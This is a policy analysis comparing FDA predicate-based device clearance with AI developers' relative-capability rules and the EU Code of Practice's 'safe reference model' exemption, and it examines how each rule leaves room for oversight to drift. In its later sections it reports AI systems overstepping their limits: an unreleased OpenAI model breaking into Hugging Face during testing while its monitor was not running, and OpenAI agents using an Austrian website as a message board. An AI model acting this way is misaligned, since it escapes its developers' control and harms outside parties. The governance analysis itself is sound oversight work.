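Draft FDA guidance from August 2024 limits a manufacturer's plan to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It suggests excluding changes to a device's operating principle, changes that could affect its intended use and a switch from prescription to over-the-counter sale. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules. The method therefore suits a program with one known task. The developer of a general-purpose AI model would find it much harder to specify what its next training run will change.

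By August 2024, a former FDA official had counted roughly three dozen authorised devices with plans, mostly in heart medicine and radiology, and the number was rising quickly. Joshua Oyster, a lawyer who advises device companies, told Medtech Insight that many companies were still cautious. Agreeing a plan with the FDA might take as long as filing a new submission later, and nobody knew how many changes counted as "limited". Little was public about what the authorised plans contained.

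He compared the plans with an earlier optional reform, which since 1997 has let accredited outside organisations review some 510(k) submissions. The share of submissions they reviewed peaked at 9.3% in 2008 and fell to 2.4% by 2020, partly because the FDA often had to redo poor reviews. Change control plans may do better because they offer something companies want, but many companies will use an optional route only if it is easier than the familiar one.

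In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) objects to the broader policy behind such flexibility. He argues that because AI is hard to test, the FDA has chosen to check less before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which it has not done well. He suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a separate centre for it. A well-drawn plan partly answers his objection, because the FDA reviews the bounds and tests in advance. But it does not help if the original clearance rested on a poor comparison, and 96% of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices came through 510(k).

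### The FDA and Congress in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers of new devices already had two routes that need no predicate, premarket approval and De Novo. FDA officials expected their 2018 reforms to send more devices through De Novo. In October 2026 they discussed further changes to it, according to RAPS's *Experts offer insights on de novo requests, MDUFA VI changes*. These changes are part of a new five-year agreement, negotiated between the FDA and the industry, on the fees that companies pay for reviews. Officials said the agreement aims to make reviews more consistent and support domestic priorities, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*.

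Other recent proposals would remove review for some devices. In February 2026 the FDA proposed to exempt certain Class II types from 510(k), according to PolicyRisk's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2026). Existing law allows it to do so. AdvaMed (2026) urged the agency to go further and revise limits on exemptions that reflect the FDA's understanding of risk in 1998. An exempt device needs no predicate, but the FDA also does not examine it before sale.

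A petition described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* would extend this to some programs that read medical images. A company with at least one earlier clearance in the same group of categories could release new programs without another 510(k) if it monitored them after sale and met other conditions. The company's record would then replace a review of the new program. That record is a weak substitute if the new program does a different job, as many descendants of the early radiology programs did.

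Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee, published a reform report in February 2026. According to Al-Faruque (2026), *Senate HELP chair proposes reforms to FDA's regulatory framework*, Cassidy calls for more predictable reviews and better pathways for medical software, and writes that developers want the FDA to make full use of change control plans. These measures are mostly meant to speed up review.

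Generative AI may put more pressure on the predicate system. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to assess devices that use it (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* called the proposed approach "competency-based", which suggests judging a device by how well it does its task. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts questioned the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year and to finish its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices.

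The FDA cleared 3,173 devices through 510(k) in 2017, more than in 2013, despite years of proposals to change the process. By then manufacturers had built products, testing programmes and business plans around decades of earlier clearances. Any rule that made those clearances less useful would immediately cost identifiable companies money, while the patients who might benefit were mostly unknown. Companies also had legitimate objections, as the dispute over old predicates showed, and the FDA relied on the process to handle thousands of applications a year. The reforms that advanced furthest either added an option or dealt with one type of device at a time. Legislators who let AI developers rely on earlier assessments should expect similar resistance if they try to tighten the rule later, especially if the law defines safety by comparison.

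## Which AI developers already use an assessed model as the yardstick?

Some developers have written comparison with earlier models into their own rules without waiting for legislators. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named this method "relative capability assessment" and defined it as comparing a new model with previously evaluated models to "make inferences about relative risk". The Forum was describing its members' practice in general, so its definition sets no margin and does not specify who decides.

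The definition also leaves open whether a "previously evaluated" model had a full assessment or only passed an earlier comparison, so chains of comparisons are possible. But the Forum expects comparison to be enough mainly for models behind the frontier. If comparison can't show that a model is below a dangerous level, the developer moves on to a bottleneck assessment, and to threat simulation if no bottleneck remains. Comparison carries little risk of drift when used this way, because the new model is weaker than one already assessed. A model somewhat stronger than its comparator is a harder case, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each written rules for it.

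### Anthropic's factor of four

Anthropic wrote the most exact rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force from May 2025 until February 2026. It required a "comprehensive assessment" of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, so the comparator was anchored. A model met that description in either of two cases:

- it had at least 4 times the comparator's effective compute, judging by automated tests in risky fields
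- six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated

Anthropic measured effective compute by performance and converted the result into a multiple of training computation. If the comparator's test score would have risen by three points with each doubling of its training computation, a new model that scores six points higher has four times the effective compute, because six points correspond to two doublings.

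Anthropic planned to combine results from several subjects, such as coding and science, into a single scale, which can hide a large gain in one subject. If a model had 1.5 times its comparator's effective compute in coding and 6 times in biology, an equally weighted average on a logarithmic scale would be 3 times, and the model would stay under the limit. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

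Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long initial phase of training. That would miss later gains from fine-tuning, better prompts or software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic had no good measure of those gains, so it used elapsed time as a proxy. Even an unchanged model could therefore require an assessment after enough time, because people might have learned to get more out of it.

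If a model was under both limits, Anthropic considered no further testing necessary. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment. That assessment required the company to identify the most likely routes to catastrophe, test the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next assessment. The company aimed to finish the assessment within about a month. The officer and the chief executive then decided whether the model was far enough below the dangerous levels.

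Crossing the limit shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. In the preliminary comparison, an unclear result did not require further testing unless the officer intervened. In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was well below a dangerous level. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had reached that level and strengthen its safeguards.

A margin of 4 is safe only if a model that has just passed a full assessment could improve fourfold without becoming dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed for this with a sixfold buffer. A model that passed with the whole buffer could have improved fourfold and still been short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict the buffer it needed. It kept the factor of 4, so a model might pass when an improvement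 of less than fourfold would make it dangerous, and the rule would still allow it to improve fourfold. The company partly compensated by letting the officer set a smaller limit on further training when a model was only just below a dangerous level.

The 2025 policy also contained a much stricter comparison, with a margin of 1. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause the training of any other model that reached the first model's effective compute.

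### Three months or six?

Anthropic's first policy called for assessments every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said the delay had allowed better testing. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to favor frequent testing over thorough testing.

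A sensitive trigger can require full assessments so often that testers don't have time to do them well, and a rushed assessment is a weak baseline for judging later models. But the longer interval also doubled the time in which unmeasured improvements could build up.

### What changed when the number went

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the factor of 4. Under version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some that only its staff use. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. A similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, applies to internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from automated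 research or from pursuing harmful goals of their own.

The changelog gives no specific reason for dropping the number and refers readers to a separate post for the thinking behind the rewrite. The number had obvious weaknesses, since Anthropic had not settled how to measure it and it applied mainly to pretraining. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training". A model improved in this way could become much more capable while its pretraining results stayed the same, and only elapsed time or the officer's discretion would have triggered an assessment.

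The new policy also covers more models. Under the old policy, a model below the margin needed no further testing. Now the next Risk Report must include every publicly released model, with evaluations of its capabilities and behaviour, so small gains can't go unexamined indefinitely and outsiders can read and criticise most of the reasoning. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together as long as it can justify the grouping, so resemblance to another model still saves work.

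However, a Risk Report may leave out anything from the 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A model released just after the cut-off could therefore be on sale for about seven months before a report covered it, unless Anthropic considered it significantly more capable. In the meantime, the public would have its system card, a document published with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards.

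The main loss was a rule that someone could show the company had broken. Outsiders could not calculate effective compute, but an employee or auditor with the test results could have pointed to a 4.5-fold increase and asked for the assessment. Proving that a model was "significantly more capable" when Anthropic thought otherwise is much harder. Device manufacturers have similar freedom when they decide whether a change could "significantly affect" safety. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not judgements of this kind.

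Unlike a fixed interval, a numerical margin also triggers an assessment sooner when progress speeds up. Elsewhere in version 3.4, Anthropic gives an illustration in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, models would reach the old fourfold limit after about seven and a half months, so the six-month deadline would usually have come first. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and models would reach the limit in less than four months, while a six-month interval would allow a ninefold gain. The limit would therefore have mattered most during rapid acceleration, when an early assessment would be especially valuable. Anthropic must now rely on its own judgement to notice such a jump between reports.

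The standard for the comparator is also looser than before. Under the old rule, the comparator was a model with a comprehensive assessment. Now it can be any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. If Anthropic accepted a model mainly because it resembled an earlier one, and published that reasoning, that model could still be the comparator for the next. A new model must also be ahead of all the analysed models, including whichever one happened to do best in testing.

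Finally, the trigger used to require a full assessment, but it now requires a published analysis of how the new model changes earlier conclusions. That analysis could be just as thorough, but the policy does not specify how much new testing it must include.

### Google starts again with each new model

Google DeepMind announced the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) and updated it in April 2026. In version 3.1 (Google, 2026), a full assessment is called a "critical capability assessment". Google carries one out before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It uses comparison only to decide whether later versions of the same model need another assessment.

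Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same initial training run. A new run therefore requires a new assessment, even if the resulting model closely resembles the last one. This usefully limits chains of comparisons, and medical device clearance has no similar limit. The limit for AI models is weaker if a company keeps finding large gains in post-training, the further training that follows the initial run.

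For a later version, the comparator is the last checkpoint, or saved state of the model, that had a critical capability assessment. After a round of post-training, Google compares the new version with that checkpoint, considering features such as its size and its results on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version meets both of these conditions:

- it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better
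- Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable

The condition about undermining Google's reasons ties the comparison to actual danger. Suppose Google accepted a model because it could not guide a novice through the laboratory work needed for a biological weapon. A later version that is much better at translation would not affect that reason, so another full assessment would add little. A version that gives better laboratory advice might undermine that reason. A margin based on a general test score could wrongly require an assessment of the first version but not the second.

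Google has to guess what an assessment would find before deciding whether to do one. If nobody suspects that a round of training in coding has also improved a model's ability in biology, nobody will doubt the earlier reasoning. FDA reviewers have the same problem with new hazards. Google may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests, which would help with the hazards it already knows about.

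A small improvement close to a dangerous level could also be missed, because it might undermine Google's reasoning without counting as a material gain in performance. The anchored comparator reduces this problem, because small gains would eventually add up to a material one. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its most serious danger levels, to warn that a model might reach one before the next assessment. These thresholds are absolute, so they work even if each update looks minor.

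Google gives no number for either condition. The framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the person or committee that decides whether an update needs a new assessment.

### OpenAI's rules for updates

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework begins with an absolute test. It covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless existing safeguards already address the risk. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models (usually smaller models trained on a larger one's output) only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

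According to a footnote, if OpenAI has found that a model is below its "High" danger level, models that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable. Fine-tuning is less predictable, because companies often do it to make a model better at something.

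The framework doesn't specify the comparator for an incremental update. It could be the last version that had its own report or the previous update, which would allow chained comparison. If someone notices that a model has come close to a dangerous level, the general test should still cover it.

The word "unexpectedly" is also a problem, because developers usually expect an update to be better, so a large planned gain would not meet the literal wording. OpenAI probably meant that planned advances would already count as new frontier models. Even so, the rule depends on the accuracy of the company's forecasts as well as the model's capabilities.

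In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies. If it does, the model first goes through automated tests that estimate whether it has reached a dangerous level of capability. The group reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives", such as testing by experts or laboratory studies, so a model covered by OpenAI's rule may not get a full assessment. OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with periodic deep dives to check the tests.

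Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to think its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. This could happen after a serious incident or further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. OpenAI completes a risk assessment before it updates the report.

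Every six months OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice

OpenAI's six-month clock therefore requires only a decision, while Anthropic's 2025 clock required an assessment. But OpenAI measures changes in capability from the last update of the report, so a review alone does not reset the baseline. The company may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, which could reveal a change sooner.

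### Triggers in practice

In February 2026 Anthropic acted on a relative trigger that was not part of its main policy. It had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Reaching this absolute threshold would have required a formal argument about the danger of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

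Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 by promising a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Opus 4.6 was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which was enough to require the report, so nobody had to settle whether the new model had reached the threshold.

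This is a strong case for relative triggers. Anthropic used comparison with a fixed, named model as an alarm when it could no longer measure the absolute level with confidence. The trigger added a duty without removing any. But "clearly exceeding" is still vague, and a company less willing to publish such a report could have argued that its new model was only slightly better.

Later in the year, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring system was not running on that model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

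The company then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models "at Sol capability and above". Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. The system checks every token, a small unit of text, and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed. That gives a company good reason to monitor only its strongest models, and an earlier model is a convenient threshold.

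This rule triggers a safeguard instead of an assessment, and a model only has to match Sol, not exceed it by some margin. Because the comparator is fixed, the rule will keep covering OpenAI's strongest models as they improve. Staff no longer have to predict whether a particular model will behave dangerously, but they do have to recognise when a model in training has reached Sol's level, and another underestimate could delay that.

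OpenAI continued to use absolute thresholds for its most serious risks. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed the company's Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to be rated that high. Astra received the rating because, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating led to stronger safeguards, and would have done so even if Astra had been only slightly more capable than its predecessor.

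OpenAI has since described requirements that do not depend on how far a model has advanced. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's rule on incremental updates may change.

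### Which rules are anchored?

Under all these rules, the developer chooses the tests, measures the difference and decides whether it is large enough to matter. As a partial check, Anthropic's oversight trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but no outside body can order a full assessment under any of the rules.

| Rule | Comparator | Margin | Who decides | Consequence | Anchored? |
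|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | 4 times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Anthropic; its Responsible Scaling Officer could order more | Comprehensive assessment | Yes |
| Anthropic, promise made with Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | "Clearly exceeding" | Anthropic | Report on sabotage risk | Yes, to a fixed model |
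| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All models whose risks it has analysed in public | "Significantly more capable" | Anthropic | Published risk analysis | Partly, because the earlier analysis need not be a full assessment |
| Google, version 3.1 | Last checkpoint with a critical capability assessment | Material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Google; no named person or committee | New critical capability assessment | Yes |
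| OpenAI, incremental updates | Not specified | "Unexpectedly significant" gain | Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases | Automated tests, then deep dives if the group asks | Not necessarily |
| OpenAI, six-monthly review | The model as of its last report update | Material change in capabilities | OpenAI | Risk assessment and updated report | Yes, apart from the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, which depends on the EU Code |
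| OpenAI's monitoring rule, as reported by Constantin | Sol | None; matching Sol is enough | OpenAI | Monitoring during reinforcement learning | Fixed model, but the rule triggers a safeguard and not an assessment |

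## How does the EU Code of Practice let a model rely on a reference model?

OpenAI's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" comes from the EU's Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can excuse a new model from some safety duties by showing that it is no more dangerous than an earlier one, called a "safe reference model". The safe reference model is the closest parallel in current AI rules to a predicate device, because the comparison removes duties instead of triggering them.

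Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

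### The full process

The safety and security chapter covers models that the AI Act classes as having systemic risk. Before such a model goes on sale, its provider (the Act's word for the company responsible for it) must complete a full risk process. The provider identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Four risks are always on the list:

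- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers

The analysis includes evaluations by the provider's own specialists and by independent outsiders. For most risks, the chapter treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for this work. The provider then sends the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

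The process amounts to a full assessment, but the provider makes the decision. It must send the report to the AI Office but doesn't need the office's approval. The provider may also go ahead without outside evaluation if it searches for qualified evaluators, finds none, and allows for the extra uncertainty.

### Which models qualify?

A provider may treat a model as a safe reference model if:

- the model was on sale before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or has completed the full process with acceptable risks and a Model Report at the AI Office
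- the provider has enough information about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable

A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if:

- the provider foresees no materially different scenario in which it could cause the harm in question
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within "a negligible margin of error"
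- no known difference between the two models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there is no other reason to expect one

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, explained the purpose using Anthropic as an example. Anthropic sells a large model called Opus and smaller ones called Sonnet and Haiku. If it trains all three at once, shows that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar safeguards, it has little left to do specifically for them. Campos presented this as one of the ways the Code concentrates effort on the frontier.

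That concentration matters because the AI Act's computing threshold now covers many ordinary models. The experts who chaired the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The comparison rule partly corrects for this outdated threshold. In Campos's example, there is also little risk of drift, because the reference model is the strongest of the three. But a provider can also use the rule for a successor that is about as capable as the reference model, not only for smaller models in the same family.

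"Similarly safe" status applies to one risk at a time, which is more precise than an overall verdict. A new model that is better at finding software flaws might be similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, and would then be exempt only for the biological risk. But the chapter doesn't require a provider to use the same reference model for every risk, so the provider could apparently cite one model for biology and another for loss of control. The FDA's ban on split predicates addresses a similar problem. Under the Code, the rule on known differences would help only if the provider foresaw the danger of combining the two models' abilities.

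### What does the status excuse?

A similarly safe model is exempt from four duties:

- **Outside evaluation.** The provider does not need independent evaluators to test the model for that risk.
- **Access after release.** Normally, the provider must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, to a version with the fewest safeguards and to any available record of the model's reasoning. A similarly safe model is exempt for that risk.
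- **Publication.** The provider does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models are similarly safe, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.
- **Six-monthly updates.** Providers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt if it is similarly safe for every risk the provider has identified.

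The publication rule does not specify whether a model must be similarly safe for every risk or only for one. Requiring this for every risk makes more sense, because the summary covers the whole model.

The provider must still identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report justifying the status of both the new model and its reference. It is less clear how much internal testing the provider can skip. The list of exemptions does not include internal evaluations, but Campos expected very little work on the smaller models. Samwald and colleagues refer to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. They also accept the general principle that providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

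Most of the explicit exemptions remove outside scrutiny. The provider chooses the reference model, runs the tests and judges the differences. If it makes a mistake, independent evaluators and researchers are less likely to notice, because they have less access to the model and less information about it. The AI Office still gets the justification, but its evaluation unit is small. The exemption from publication is particularly hard to defend, since the provider has to write the justification anyway and publishing a summary would take little extra work.

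### The Code and 510(k), clause by clause

| Question | EU Code of Practice | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparators need no assessment? | Models on sale before 10 July 2025 | Devices on sale before 28 May 1976 |
| Which later products can be comparators? | Models that have completed the full risk process | Mostly devices that the FDA cleared by comparison |
| What must the company know about the comparator? | Enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | Enough to make the comparison, which may leave out a competitor's confidential design data |
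| What difference is allowed? | No higher scores, apart from a negligible error and "minor increases" that do not materially raise the risk | New technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, if the data show equivalence |
| Who decides? | The provider, subject to later enforcement | The FDA, before sale |
| What happens if the comparator proves unsafe? | The provider has six months to find another or meet the full duties | Earlier clearances based on it normally stand |

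Both systems started with comparators that may never have been examined. This should do less harm under the Code, because an AI model from early 2025 can serve as a reference only for models about as capable as it is, whereas a device from 1976 could support a long line of more advanced products. As the frontier advances, fewer new models will qualify.

The grace period for existing models is also temporary. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules for these models from 2027. Those still on sale will then need their own assessments. A model that its provider withdrew before then might never be assessed, but the chapter would apparently still accept it as a reference.

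An older model may also have been acceptable only because of its safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, notes that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly having reached a dangerous level of capability in biology and applied safeguards to match. Opus 4 went on sale in May 2025, so its release date would allow it to be a reference model without the full process. A new model with the same scores but weaker safeguards could be much more dangerous. Benchmarks would not show the difference, but the provider should catch it when comparing safeguards.

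The Code requires more knowledge of the comparator than 510(k) does. It presumes that a provider knows enough about its own models. For another company's model, the presumption applies only if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, the numerical values it learned in training. That excludes most closed models. The security rules are looser, since they exempt any model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

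However, the presumption about a provider's own models is generous. A developer has the parameters and training records but may still not know everything the model can do. For example, OpenAI underestimated its own model before the Hugging Face breach. If the provider has underestimated both models in the same way, the comparison will still look sound.

#### No higher on any test

Another difference is that manufacturers can use 510(k) for improved products, while the Code requires a new model's capabilities to stay at or below the reference model's, with small exceptions. Most new flagship models will probably fail that test because their developers built them to be more capable, so the Code's exemption is much narrower than 510(k) clearance.

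The limit applies to each relevant benchmark separately, so averaging cannot hide a large gain in biology behind a small gain in coding, as it could on the combined scale in Anthropic's old policy. But providers must allow some margin when they apply the limit. Suppose a new model and its reference model are equally capable and take ten independent tests. Chance decides which one scores higher on each test, so the new model would score at or below the reference model on all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts.

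The width of the margin of error therefore matters a great deal, but the chapter gives no number. It also tells providers to allow for uncertainty by "incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin", which makes the comparison stricter, while a margin of error makes it more lenient. As its tests became noisier, a cautious provider would require the new model to score clearly below its reference, while a lenient one would dismiss larger differences as error.

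Providers may also disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Some tolerance is reasonable because a ban on any increase would exclude many harmless models, but the provider decides which increases are minor.

The provider also has some choice of tests, since the official text requires only "relevant" and state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition, has different wording that requires tests of both general capabilities and those specific to each risk. That would be a better rule, but Zacherl tells readers to rely on the official PDF.

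#### When a reference model loses its status

Device law has no general way to revisit products whose predicate turns out to be faulty. Under the Code, a provider whose reference model loses its status has six months to either find another suitable reference model or meet all the duties it had skipped for the new model, including any missing parts of the full process. Because each Model Report must justify the choice of reference model, the AI Office should be able to identify which other models are affected.

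Six months is a long time when developers release new models every few months, and a provider might retire the model before the deadline. Switching to another reference model may also solve little. If a hidden weakness comes from training data that several models share, a comparison with another of those models could show no problem even though the new model is no safer.

Other rules can require action sooner. The listed reasons to update a Model Report include a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", and reference models count as similar. An incident with the reference model should therefore prompt the provider to reconsider the new one within a reasonable time. If the provider finds the new model's risks unacceptable, it has to restrict the model, withdraw it or make it safe before proceeding. These rules depend on someone discovering the problem and the provider acknowledging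 it, and the same dependence is the main weakness of device recalls.

### Can a similarly safe model become a reference model?

Samwald and colleagues do not directly say whether a similarly safe model can itself serve as a reference model, but their wording suggests it cannot. Apart from models that were on sale before July 2025, a reference model must have completed the full process. Under the rule on lost status, a similarly safe model may still have to complete parts of that process that were exempted or reduced. A model with parts outstanding has not completed the process, so it should not qualify. On this reading, the Code requires anchored comparison for every newer reference model.

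A provider could argue instead that a similarly safe model has completed the full process if it followed the rules, even without outside evaluation. Every covered model must go through that process before sale, and the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the rules for it. The provision for companies that can't find an evaluator supports this argument, because it shows that a model can complete the process without outside testing.

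Suppose a fully assessed model scores 60 on a test and its provider treats one extra point as a minor increase. Each of the next ten models scores one point higher than the one before. If similarly safe models can become reference models, all ten could qualify as similarly safe, and the tenth would score 70. If they can't, only the first could qualify, with a score of 61, and the second would need the full process. The provider would also have to find no material increase in risk at each step, but small steps make that easier to argue.

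The stricter reading fits the chapter's purpose better. According to its introduction, every rule should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and an unlimited chain would work against that aim. This is still only an interpretation, and the European Commission page on the Code does not address the question. The page does describe a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to make the Code's application consistent. The chairs who drafted the chapter also wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance. A short statement that a similarly safe model cannot serve as a reference until it has completed the skipped parts would settle the matter.

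### When does a modified model become a new one?

The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act contain another relative rule, for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to the guidelines as quoted by PYMNTS. The Commission uses the computing power spent on the modification as an indication of such a change. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the threshold as more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

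If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a company could use up to 2 × 10^25 on its modification before crossing that line. Even then, its duties as a provider cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The original model is the comparator, and a third of its training compute is the margin. The margin is easy to check in advance, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the modification is. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards may need only a tiny fraction of the original computation.

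Modifications could also build up. If each one counts separately, three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original computation, and together add 90% without any of them exceeding the threshold. The last company might still meet the general test of significant change, depending on whether the Commission compared its version with the original or with the version it received.

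The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider. As Orrick explains, anything it builds on the same large pretraining run, including through later fine-tuning, remains the same model. These updates are covered by a different relative trigger in the Code, which also appears in OpenAI's governance framework. The provider must update its Model Report if its case for accepting the risks may no longer hold, for instance because new tools or more computing power at run time have materially changed what the model can do.

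If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the full process before releasing the new version, though it can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply. This trigger resembles Google's rule for later versions of a model, and neither has a numerical margin. Gradual updates should eventually trigger it, because each version has to fit the case the provider made in its last report.

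### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code had little force in its first year, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers include restricting access to a model, as well as evaluations and fines. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission can check a provider's claim that a model is similarly safe. It could ask for the documents that support the claim, or test both models itself. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that providers can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access. This gives them a reason to make the comparison carefully, even though nobody has to approve it before sale.

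Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Cornelißen says there were more than 30 recipients, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not disclose whether Anthropic or OpenAI had received a request.

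In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a website in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report, although the law requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Before ordering any of these measures, it would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the provider could offer commitments.

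None of these reported actions concerned a reference model, and no provider appears to have publicly claimed the status for a particular model. Companies may already be using it, since OpenAI's governance framework and METR's template both provide for it. They would have to tell the AI Office, but the status would exempt them from publishing a summary that might have told outsiders they were using it.

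## What happens when the comparison is with a competitor's model?

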